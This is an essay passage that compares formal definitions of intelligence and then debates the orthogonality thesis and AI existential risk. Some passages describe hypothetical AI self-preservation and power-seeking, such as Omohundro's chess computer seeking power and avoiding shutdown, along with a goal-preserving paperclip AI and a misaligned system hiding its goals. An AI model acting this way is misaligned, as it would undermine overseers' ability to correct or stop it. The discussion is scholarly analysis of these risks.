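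Because V is an *expected* reward, luck does not count either. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is saying yes every time, but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive by luck. By the same reasoning, a company does not show intelligence by making a fortune on a bet it had no good reason to take.

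### How much depends on the weights

Measuring K requires choosing a "reference machine", in effect a programming language for the descriptions. Switching languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits, but because the length is an exponent, a change of 10 bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could reorder the agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machines were simple.

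Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, some reference machine brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. They chose a language in which the shortest program describes a world where an agent that departs even once from the favoured behaviour never gets a reward again. That world then receives nearly all the weight, so only agents that conform score well.

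The same method can give a highly capable agent a low score. Suppose that 99.9% of the weight falls on an environment in which one opening action leads to full reward for ever and another leads to none. Every agent that chooses well on its first move scores above 0.999, and every agent that chooses badly scores below 0.001, however well it acts afterwards. Leike and Hutter use an environment of this kind to lower the score of AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score. By this measure, AIXI is the most intelligent agent on the reference machine it was built for, but it scores close to zero on another.

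Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and nobody would choose them in good faith. But nobody has exactly defined a natural machine, and Leike and Hutter report that one serious attempt, by Markus Müller in 2010, failed. Deep Blue's low score is therefore reasonable given weights that look plausible, and someone who thinks chess matters more than the switch game has made no mathematical error. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for choosing these weights.

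Efficiency plays almost no part in Legg and Hutter's definition. Other researchers had included it, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who defined intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter consider such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Their definition does reward one kind of efficiency, learning quickly from few observations, because an agent that does so starts collecting rewards sooner and gets a higher score.

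### Bits of optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer best known for his warnings about AI, disagrees with them about resources. He starts with a measure of how hard a result is to reach by accident. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) he proposes ranking all possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, and counting those at least as good as the outcome it achieved:

optimisation power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

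A system that reaches an outcome in the top 1/1,024 of those possible has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. A feed of ten posts can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so software that always finds the highest-scoring order exerts almost 22 bits. But once each post has a predicted score, a few lines of code can sort them.

A reader called Toby pressed this point in the comments on Yudkowsky's later post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). He imagined a program that must output ten million binary digits with no two neighbours the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, so a program that prints one of them exerts 9,999,999 bits. A program that must output ten million digits of pleasant music exerts fewer bits because many more strings are acceptable, though its task is far harder. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating digits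 look easy only because we immediately see how to write a short program for them. He argued that a mind that could only try random strings and be told whether each was right would find the digits harder than the music.

One also has to decide which outcomes were possible and how likely each was without the system. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) represents this as a default probability distribution, which can describe what would happen if the system did nothing or if it took some standard action. A thermostat that holds a house at 20 degrees achieves a lot compared with no heating in January, but very little compared with no heating in May.

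A similar difficulty arises if we choose the system's preferences after seeing what it did, because any outcome can then look like a success. Any particular sequence of thirty coin tosses has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, and we could claim afterwards that somebody wanted exactly the sequence that came up. Yudkowsky answers that attributing a goal to something should shorten our description of what we observe, even when the description includes the goal. If a coin always lands heads, adding that it wants to doesn't make the description shorter. Attributing a goal to a thermostat helps little, since the rule "heat when it is below 20 degrees" already describes nearly everything it will do. But most of us cannot predict the chess program Deep Blue's next move, though we can predict that it will win, and "it is trying to win" is the shortest way to explain why.

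Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization", so a system with optimisation power must also be efficient and work across domains to count as intelligent. Deep Blue does not work across domains. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* says that taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand would be creative in real life, but a program that knows only legal moves can neither think of this nor defend against it. The feed-ranking software and the thermostat also fail to work across domains.

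Yudkowsky added efficiency to his definition of intelligence because of natural selection. Evolution has produced wings and eyes, which are extremely improbable arrangements of matter, but it took billions of years of trial and error. He wanted a definition under which human engineers, who work much faster, count as more intelligent. He first suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this made little sense and proposed using a production function, which gives a system's output on a task for each combination of inputs.

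In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky largely concedes that his ratio of optimisation to computing was "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion computing steps and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, their ratios are equal. But an 80-bit outcome is about a trillion times rarer than a 40-bit one, so the mind that finds it with only twice the computing may be far better designed. He settles for a more modest comparison, in which one system is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources, though this leaves many pairs of systems unranked.

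An airline is one of the hard cases. Every day it gets thousands of passengers, crews and suitcases to the right cities, which random movements would practically never do, and it can take on other kinds of work. But it uses tens of thousands of people, a fleet of aircraft and a lot of money. One reader objected that optimisation power was hard to distinguish from wealth and power, which also make unlikely results possible. Market prices help a little, because they show which of two airlines runs the same flights for less money. They would not help us compare an airline with a person or a computer program that uses entirely different resources. Yudkowsky points out that they also can't be used to measure the intelligence of a whole economy, because the economy sets the prices itself.

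### Learning something new

François Chollet, a French AI researcher, shifts attention from what a system can do to how it came to be able to do it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system can use its experience and its "priors" to become skilled at tasks it has never met before. "Priors" are what the system has before it starts, such as inborn knowledge or rules that programmers wrote in. Skill, as *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes him explaining, is only the output of the process. If we leave out the weights for different tasks and the averaging over ways of training the system, his formula comes to this:

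intelligence = average over tasks of [θ × GD ÷ (P + E)]

Here θ is the skill level the system reaches, GD is the generalisation difficulty (how much the task demands beyond what the system's training covered), and P and E are the relevant priors and experience. If two systems reach the same skill at equally unfamiliar tasks, but one needs a hundred times as much prior knowledge and experience, it scores a hundredth as high.

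Systems that do one thing well rate lower under Chollet's definition than under the others. A thermostat learns nothing, and its makers anticipated everything it will do. Deep Blue met positions its makers had never seen, but people had supplied its knowledge of chess and it could not have learnt draughts, so the intelligence in its victory belonged mostly to the engineers. The feed-ranking software learns, and it can get better at predicting reactions to a new kind of post. But it does so after recording an immense number of clicks and comments, and under this definition a system scores lower when it uses more experience to learn.

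It is hard to know what to count as a company's experience (E). An airline that wants to run hotels can hire people who have run hotels for twenty years. If E includes only the airline's own history, the airline looks highly intelligent, because it has acquired a new skill in a few weeks with almost no experience. If E also includes what the new managers learnt in their careers, the airline has mostly bought an existing skill. Chollet designed his measure for learners with a definite stock of priors, but a company can add to its stock whenever it has the money.

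Chollet also built a test on this idea, now called ARC-AGI. In the original version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle is new, and solving it should require only basic knowledge that all humans share, such as what an object is. AI systems beat the first version using large amounts of computing, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts, so the organisers released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in its 2025 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles, but that contest result is a year old and doesn't show what the strongest models can do in late 2026.

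The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, dates from March 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report on the previous contest, describes it as the first major change of format since 2019. It replaces still grids with small interactive worlds, and a player has to find out how each one works and what the goal is. The scoring follows Chollet's definition closely. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each completed level is scored by dividing the number of actions in a strong human result by the number the system took, then squaring the ratio. If the human baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 40 gets 25%, and one that takes 200 gets 1%. A system could therefore finish every level and still score close to zero.

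The score counts actions in the game but not the computation between them, which also uses resources. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't capture what Chollet wants to measure.

A common objection is that the tests may themselves be too specialised. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that ARC, which is meant to expose narrow ability, may only measure an aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. A system can also know more than an educated adult about law or medicine and still do badly on the puzzles. Chollet would answer that such knowledge is skill, not intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* doubts that our loose everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts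 that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

### Doing better than blind search

All the definitions so far have something in common: a system that can do only one thing gets little credit from them, unless the weights happen to favour it. The philosopher Robert Chis-Ciure and the biologist Michael Levin offer a definition on which it can get a lot. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, wanted to compare the intelligence of cells, worms and animals with brains without assuming that a brain is necessary. They start from a "problem space", which specifies the possible states of a system, the moves between them, the moves that are impossible, a way of evaluating states, and how far ahead the system looks. They then ask how much effort the system saves compared with moving at random:

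K = log₁₀ (cost of blind search ÷ cost of the system's own search)

A K of 0 means that the system does no better than chance, and each extra point means another tenfold gain in efficiency over blind search. This K is unrelated to the K in Legg and Hutter's formula. In one example, an amoeba follows a chemical trail to food ten body lengths away. It takes about 100 seconds, while a cell wandering at random would need about 17,500. The amoeba is therefore roughly 175 times as efficient, which gives a K of about 2.2.

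Their other example is the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*. When biologists put it in water containing barium chloride, its head disintegrates. Within 37 days it grows a new head that tolerates the poison, and the activity of about 2,700 of its genes has changed. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that the worm needed the right combination of ten of these genes, out of more than 10^27 possible combinations. Even if 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, testing them all would take about 10^20 years, so K is about 21.

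That number depends heavily on the assumption of ten genes. If five were enough, the same calculation would give a K of just under 9, even though the worm had done the same thing. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that K "is only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search the system is compared with. They consider it a strength of the method that researchers have to state this comparison. They also insist that K always belongs to one particular problem space.

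On this measure, all four cases count as intelligent to some degree. Suppose switching a heater on and off at random takes 100 minutes to bring a room to the right temperature and a thermostat takes 10. The thermostat's K is then 1. If a chess position requires five exact moves in a row, with 30 legal moves each time, a random player would need about 24 million attempts against the same replies. A program that wins at the first attempt has a K of about 7.4. Software that finds the best order for ten posts has a K of about 6.6, which is its 22 bits of optimisation on a different scale. A company has a different K for each problem it faces. It will usually be high, but so will the K of any competent person, because random action is a very weak baseline.

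These numbers do not show that the flatworm is more intelligent than the chess program, because they come from different problem spaces with different baselines, and Chis-Ciure and Levin, unlike Legg and Hutter, offer no total across problems. Someone who calls a feed-ranking system intelligent because it is very good at its one job can still cite Chis-Ciure and Levin's definition, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, though the definition does not settle whether this is a good use of the word.

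Even this definition requires more than performance under normal conditions. Chis-Ciure and Levin borrow the psychologist William James's idea of reaching a fixed goal by variable means, and they speak of reaching it "despite unforeseen obstacles". The flatworm impresses them because its ancestors probably never encountered barium as a poison. A thermostat compensates for an open window by heating for longer, but if the boiler breaks it has no other method. A K calculated from ordinary days would not reveal this limitation.

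### Why one number may not be enough

A single score may be the wrong goal. The Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose two, capability and generality, in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). They sort tasks by difficulty and record the share a system solves at each level. Capability is the area under the resulting curve. Generality is 1 divided by the curve's spread, which measures how far the system's successes are concentrated on the easier tasks.

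Suppose there are ten levels of difficulty with ten tasks at each. Anna solves every task on levels 1 to 5 and none above. Ben solves half the tasks on every level. Both solve 50 tasks, so they have equal capability, but Anna is more general because we can rely on her for anything up to level 5. Deep Blue is an extreme version of Ben. It solved some very hard problems but failed nearly all the easy ones, since hardly any of them were about chess. A thermostat has low capability and is not general. An airline can solve hard problems and most of the easy ones, so it should score well on both capability and generality. On this view, someone who calls a chess program brilliant and someone who calls it hopelessly limited may be reporting different measurements of the same program.

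Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that any small set of numbers could measure general intelligence. They think of it as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's starting point. But they see no non-arbitrary way to list and weight all the goals and environments. A system might score 3.56 under one model and very differently under another that is just as plausible. Leike and Hutter's theorem provides some mathematical support for this view by showing how far the choice of weights can change the result.

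Chilson and Schwitzgebel think humans are an odd standard too. We cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and nearly all our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", better than any human at some things and worse than most at others, with surprising mistakes even in subjects where it excels. We therefore cannot rule out general intelligence because of an absurd error, or prove it from a superb result on one kind of test. Both points apply to companies, such as an airline that can keep 300 aircraft moving through a snowstorm but takes three months to refund a ticket.

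Some comparisons are still possible without a single scale. If one system does at least as well as another at every task and better at some, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also accept that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. Few people would dispute that an airline has wider abilities than a thermostat. It is harder to say whether the airline is more intelligent than one of its pilots, because each can do things the other can't.

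### What "efficient" means

People who call a platform or a company merely efficient usually mean task efficiency, which is how well, and with how few resources, a system does one given task. Yudkowsky also uses "efficient" in a much more demanding sense, which *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains on Arbital, a former website about AI safety and other subjects. This sense is always relative to an observer and a domain. An agent is *epistemically* efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. It may not know the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you should not be able to say in advance that its guess will be 10% too high, because it could have used your reasoning to correct the guess.

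An agent is *instrumentally* efficient relative to you if its strategy always serves its own preferences at least as well as the best strategy you can think of. Suppose somebody predicts that an AI built to make paperclips will follow a certain plan, and you can think of another that seems likely to produce more paperclips. If the AI is instrumentally efficient, then either it won't follow the predicted plan, your plan has a flaw you missed, or the predicted plan is better than it looks.

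An agent can be efficient in only one of these senses. Arbital compares epistemic efficiency to the prices of heavily traded shares, which often turn out to be wrong, though hardly anyone can reliably predict in which direction. But a stock market does not choose strategies, and nobody can get one to design a nuclear power plant. A modern chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player. If it makes what looks like a blunder, the player should assume the move is good. A thermostat is not efficient in this sense even at heating, because you can think of a better strategy, such as turning the heating on an hour before you get home. The feed-ranking software is also not efficient relative to some of its users. A woman may know that she would comment on her sister's wedding photos, which the software has placed twentieth.

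In a small enough domain, instrumental efficiency requires almost no intelligence. A short list of rules, for example, is enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Efficiency amounts to superintelligence only if it holds across all domains and relative to all of humanity, and Arbital denies that companies come close to that standard. A commenter on the page replied that hardly any argument about the dangers of AI needs such a strong assumption, because a system can cause most of the same problems without being smarter than people in every way.

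"Efficient" therefore has at least five meanings in this debate, and a system can satisfy one of them and fail the rest.

| Sense | What one compares | Range of tasks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task efficiency | How well and how cheaply a system does a task, compared with another system or with blind search | One given task | Software that finds the highest-scoring order for ten posts |
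| Efficiency of learning | Skill at new tasks, compared with the prior knowledge and experience the system needed | Many tasks, all of them unfamiliar | A player who masters an unknown game in 20 actions |
| Optimisation per unit of resources | How rare the outcome is, compared with the computing, time or money spent | Many domains, if it is to count as intelligence | An engineer who designs in a year what evolution took millions of years to produce |
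| Epistemic efficiency | The system's estimates, compared with any correction you could predict | Whatever domain one specifies | Prices of heavily traded shares over a month |
| Instrumental efficiency | The system's strategy, compared with the best you can think of for reaching its goal | Whatever domain one specifies | A chess program playing an ordinary player |

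## Does calling such a system intelligent confuse intelligence with efficiency at one task?

Critics who refuse to call a company or a platform intelligent usually have task efficiency in mind. They suspect that somebody has watched a system do one job very well and mistaken this for intelligence. In steps, the objection is:

1. The company or platform is very good at raising one metric, such as profit or time spent.
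2. Success at one task shows only task efficiency.
3. Intelligence takes more than that: either competence at many other tasks, or the judgement to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing.
4. So people who call the company or platform intelligent are misusing the word.

The steps come from different writers, some of whom themselves compare companies with AI. Chiang supports step 1 by describing technology companies as pursuing their goals "with monomaniacal focus". The blogger Scott Alexander criticised Chiang's essay in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), but agrees that capitalism "optimizes relentlessly for money". For step 2, the philosophers Müller and Cannon give the example, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), of a chess program that optimises its play without even knowing what the pieces look like. In step 3, the demand for competence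 at many tasks comes from Legg and Hutter's definition and from Yudkowsky's, and the demand for judgement about goals comes from Chiang.

Yudkowsky came close to step 4 in a comment on *The UFAI among us*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that calls companies AIs. ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI, one whose goals conflict with ours.) He complained that people who call companies superintelligences are trying to "reinterpret the category-word", and found it odd that they never say the same of governments and religions. Some do, including Kuipers, who puts unions, governments and churches in the same genus as profit-seeking companies. Yudkowsky was also attacking the claim that companies are superintelligent, which is much easier to reject than the claim that they are intelligent to some degree.

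The objection goes wrong between steps 1 and 2 because it treats raising one metric as doing one task. Software that puts ten posts in the best order does one task, but a company may have to design products, borrow money, hire engineers, fight lawsuits and lobby a parliament to raise its profits. Step 2 can therefore be true without applying to the company.

### A narrow goal or a narrow ability

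The table separates what a system is trying to achieve from what it is able to do.

| | Narrow ability | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow goal | A chess program, which tries only to win at chess and can do nothing else | A company that cares only about profit but can do many kinds of work to get it |
| Broad goal | A village charity that wants its neighbours to flourish in every way but only knows how to dig wells | A doctor who can turn her hand to most things and cares about her patients, her family and her town |

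A company belongs in the top right only if it pursues profit alone and has a wide range of abilities. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* accepts that companies have such abilities, and lists general intelligence among them because companies are made up of people who have it. Facebook has two places in the table because the name can refer to the ranking software or the company. The software belongs with the chess program, but the company's staff can also negotiate a settlement with 47 states, which no ranking formula can do.

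People who apply the objection about breadth to a whole company argue that it can't be very intelligent because it pursues only clicks. They mistakenly infer a narrow ability from a narrow goal. A competent swindler may want only money and still have a wide range of abilities. Chiang instead reasons from general ability to a better goal, arguing that anything really clever would see that clicks aren't worth pursuing. His inference is harder to judge, and philosophers still disagree about it.

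A system's inputs can be narrow too. In a paper for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, Richard Danzig groups markets, bureaucracies and machines together as artificial intelligences. He argues that they all reduce reality to a few inputs, such as prices, entries on forms or bits, and then look for patterns in those inputs. This may help explain how a company full of capable people can act on a narrow goal. If its senior managers mostly see a page of core metrics, they have to learn about anything the page omits in some other way.

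### Is "narrow AI" intelligent?

The objection about breadth applies to chess programs and ranking software. One reply is that "narrow AI" is an established term for such systems. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a test built from decisions machines face in science fiction, lists chess and Go as examples of "narrow intelligence". Müller and Cannon, who are otherwise strict about the word "intelligence", call AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, a superintelligent game player.

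This reply shows that the phrase is normal usage, but not what a listener may infer from it. "Narrow" cancels much of what "intelligence" would otherwise suggest, somewhat as "toy" does in "toy car". Someone can correctly call Facebook's feed a narrow AI, but can't conclude from that description that it will anticipate a regulator's next move.

Another reply is that intelligence comes in degrees, so we do not have to decide whether a system has crossed some line. Legg and Hutter's formula, for example, gives Deep Blue a very low score, but not zero. This answers the objection that a chess program has no intelligence at all, though it also means granting a little intelligence to thermostats. But a narrow system does not become general just by getting better at its task. Müller and Cannon ask why AlphaGo, which beat the best human players, is still no threat to humanity, and the reason is probably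 not that it lacks skill at Go.

Alexander avoids the problem by calling companies and future superintelligences "non-human optimizers", a category that also includes evolution, which optimises for reproductive fitness, and politics, which optimises for electability. The term is enough to support the complaint that something is pushing hard towards a bad target, but not the warning that a platform will outwit those who try to restrain it, because evolution is also an optimizer and does not plan.

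### Chiang's argument from insight

Chiang's objection applies however many tasks a system can do. He starts with a story Elon Musk told a journalist, about a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Such an AI would need very wide abilities. Chiang was puzzled that it could solve problems no human could, yet never stepped back to ask whether its course of action was a good idea, as nearly every adult has done.

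Chiang calls the missing ability insight. Psychologists use the word for a patient's awareness of their own illness, and he extends it to recognising patterns in one's own behaviour. Insight is a form of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, and he considers it the best test of whether an AI has reached human-level cognition.

Chiang argues that companies are machines that fail this test. He knows that people run them, and presumes that those people are capable of insight. But he argues that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it, and erodes that capacity by making them replace their own judgement of what is good with "whatever the market decides". He thinks companies share a defect with the AIs in the disaster stories, and that a real superintelligence ought not to have it. He is therefore using the comparison to criticise companies, not to show that they are superintelligent.

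Facebook's record fits this only in part. By Chiang's broader definition, the company had some insight, because its researchers had worked out how the points formula was changing political posts. But Zuckerberg protected the metric when staff proposed a remedy that might lower it. Noticing what one is doing, asking whether it is worth doing and acting on the answer are separate abilities, and Facebook was much better at noticing than at acting.

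Kuipers would describe the same failure as a lack of conscience. He compares companies that do no more than avoid punishment to people near the bottom of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development. A person at that level can still be an excellent accountant, and Kuipers sees no contradiction in calling such companies intelligent. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on the design of AI systems, uses "wisdom" only for asking whether a goal deserves to be pursued, and argues that when a system fails to ask this, "the intelligence is unimpaired". The paper admits that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom isn't sharp and that wisdom is currently harder to measure.

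Ordinary speech supports both sides. We call a man stupid for ruining his health to win a pub bet, but we also call some fraudsters brilliant. So it matters less whether insight is part of intelligence or separate from it than whether the two occur together in practice. If a system were clever enough to defeat everyone who tried to stop it, would the same cleverness lead it to give up a worthless goal?

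### The orthogonality thesis

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that it need not. His orthogonality thesis, which Müller and Cannon quote, holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. His examples of possible final goals include counting grains of sand and making paperclips. Müller and Cannon take "more or less" to allow for paradoxical exceptions, such as the goal of becoming less intelligent.

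In one variant of chess, for example, a player wins by losing all their pieces. A program needs the same skill at looking ahead in this variant as in standard chess, and that skill doesn't determine which game is the right one to play.

The thesis is weaker than people often suppose. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates it as the claim that being very good at working out means to ends does not guarantee that a system will care about human welfare or what is morally good, or that it will dislike power. This implies nothing about which goals are likely, so the thesis could be true even if every AI ever built turned out to be kind.

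Bostrom's thesis is a weak reply to Chiang's use of the word "intelligence", because the two mean different things by it. Bostrom means the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which can unsurprisingly serve any goal. The thesis is a stronger objection to Chiang's prediction that a superintelligent AI "ought to realize" that strawberry fields everywhere are in nobody's interest, its own included. An AI that cares only about strawberries might realise that the fields are in nobody else's interest, but they would still be in its own.

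Some critics think the thesis is misleading about real minds, whatever is possible in principle. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. It concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" and that the paperclip story is highly unrealistic. The premise is plausible, but it doesn't show that the values will be good for anybody else. A wolf's values, for example, lead it to kill sheep. Kuipers gives a similar evolutionary account of companies, in which those that survive competition concentrate on accumulating and protecting wealth.

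*The UFAI among us* draws a more hopeful conclusion from companies. It argues that they have come to value loyalty, alliances, status and independence much as we do, despite having different bodies and needs. It suggests that human values are a predictable response to competition at a particular level of intelligence. If so, a new intelligent agent facing similar competition might come to share them. Readers objected that alliances and status are useful for almost any goal, so a company may seek them without valuing them for their own sake. They also pointed out that companies rarely get bored and do not give each other money out of compassion, and that people build companies, which could explain any resemblance.

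Language models provide newer evidence. *SciFi-Benchmark* reports results that appear to challenge the orthogonality thesis, because systems seem to acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that language models' moral understanding makes them much less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI destroys the world because it takes an order too literally. But these models learnt from human writing, and developers also trained them to behave well, so they cannot show that intelligence by itself produces decent goals. A system could also understand morality without acting on it, as a fraudster does. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* accepts that goals may go wrong to some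 degree in unfamiliar situations, and that a system with bad goals would have a reason to hide them.

### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon raise a different difficulty. They think that the usual argument for existential risk from AI needs the orthogonality thesis but is not entitled to it. They reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
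2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They believe both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, as in the usual definition of superintelligence. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of a word between premises is invalid. For example, it is invalid to argue that a feather is light, and what is light cannot be dark, so a feather cannot be dark.

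Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in one sense throughout. They think that if both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. Humans can reflect on their goals, and a person brought up to maximise paperclips could come to see that this was a strange way to spend a life. Something that far exceeds human performance should be able to do the same. One could answer that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, would not bother to, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the result. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result.

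Müller and Cannon think the premise about control becomes doubtful if both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo is superb at winning games of Go, but it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside what they call its "frame", meaning its view of what is relevant to the problem. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that does this when it realises it would win more games with more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and no risk of being turned off. Müller and Cannon object that the intelligence of a system able to widen its frame that far is no longer merely instrumental, and they see no reason why it would stop before considering whether chess matters.

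They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep redefining the problem as the battlefield changes and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

This example supports their case less than they suggest. The general gives up a battle because she still wants to win the war. She revises an instrumental goal to serve a higher one, just as the strawberry AI or a profit-seeking company would. Asking whether the war is just would be a different kind of reflection, and many excellent generals seem never to have done it.

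Müller and Cannon's "general intelligence" thus combines competence at many tasks with readiness to question one's final goals. The objection to calling companies intelligent also fails to separate the two. The premise about control requires only the competence, because an AI that could outdo us at science, strategy and persuasion would be hard to control whether or not it questioned its final goals. Müller and Cannon have found a real gap in the argument, since defining intelligence as skill at choosing means proves nothing about such an AI's goals. But to show that the argument fails, they need a reason to think that an AI this competent would also question its final goals.

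Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved Go program and ask which thoughts it could have. Defenders of the standard argument suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They do not suppose that it could think that stabbing people hurts them, that a promise is worth keeping, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this line arbitrary.

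Müller and Cannon also consider two extra assumptions that might save the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so reflection has nothing to discover. They reply that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor defended this view, and that it would make existential "risk" merely a matter of taste. The second is that an AI might see what is right but have no motivation to do it, as happens to people when their will is weak. Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move us to act, while Kant thought that reason could. Müller and Cannon allow the possibility, but say that anyone who relies on it must defend it and no longer needs the orthogonality thesis.

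They do not conclude that AI is safe. A highly capable instrumental system could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and they say they may have missed a sound argument for existential risk.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) argues that the standard case needs only instrumental intelligence. He finds it hard to name any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental. A paperclip-making AI could then use even ethical reasoning to make paperclips, for example by predicting what people will object to.

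He takes Müller and Cannon's four possibilities in turn. A superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, because humans can. How often it did so could depend on its design. If it revised its goals, it would act on the new ones, because an AI's goals are by definition whatever it acts to achieve. The remaining possibility is that it would reflect and change nothing, which he considers the normal outcome.

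His reason is that an agent needs some standard for comparing goals. Suppose the paperclip AI wonders whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. It still cares only about paperclips, so "better" means "leading to more paperclips", and keeping its present goal nearly always does that. Writers on AI risk call this tendency goal integrity. Häggström allows some exceptions. In one, a more powerful AI threatens to smash the paperclip AI and all the paperclips it can find, but offers 10^17 paperclips if the paperclip AI rewrites its goal and helps preserve ecosystems. The paperclip AI calculates that accepting will lead to more paperclips, so it accepts and stops caring about them.

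The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent system could not rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips, and must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal came along. This keeps the theory consistent, but it also means that no change of goal could count as evidence against it. By this reasoning, a student who takes up moral philosophy to win debates and ends up giving away half his income never had winning as his final goal. Häggström later conceded that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

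He answers the lists of thoughts by distinguishing the ability to consider a statement from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go program could consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. But if "utility" means games won, the statement that it does is false, and an intelligent system avoids believing false things. If we instead define utility as pleasure minus suffering, the program can agree that the killings would reduce it and still not care. The line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary is therefore easy to explain, since it separates thoughts that help to win at Go from those that do not.

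Häggström's view also reverses Chiang's test. People step back and reconsider their lives partly because they don't know what they want, and they try different aims until one suits them. An AI with a precisely defined goal would have less need to do this. Häggström writes that the closest human parallel to such dedication is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next shot. The comparison is awkward for his side, because most of us would say that the addict's judgement has failed, however cleverly he plans the theft.

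He recognises that he could be wrong if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and whoever discovers them must act on them. A superintelligence would then abandon its goal of making paperclips. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because philosophers dispute all three parts. Even if it were true, humans might not survive. Bostrom has considered that morality might require maximising pleasure, in which case a perfectly moral AI might want to convert all matter, including humans, into whatever experiences pleasure most efficiently.

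Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested one intermediate possibility to Häggström, in which an agent's goals drift as it reflects until they settle at one of a limited number of stable points. Designers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis implies, and would have to start the AI near a stable point that people could accept. Because the conclusion of the standard argument is only that there is a risk, Häggström thinks that uncertainty about these possibilities lowers the probability of disaster, but not to zero. He estimated it at around 10% over the next hundred years.

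### The exchange on LessWrong

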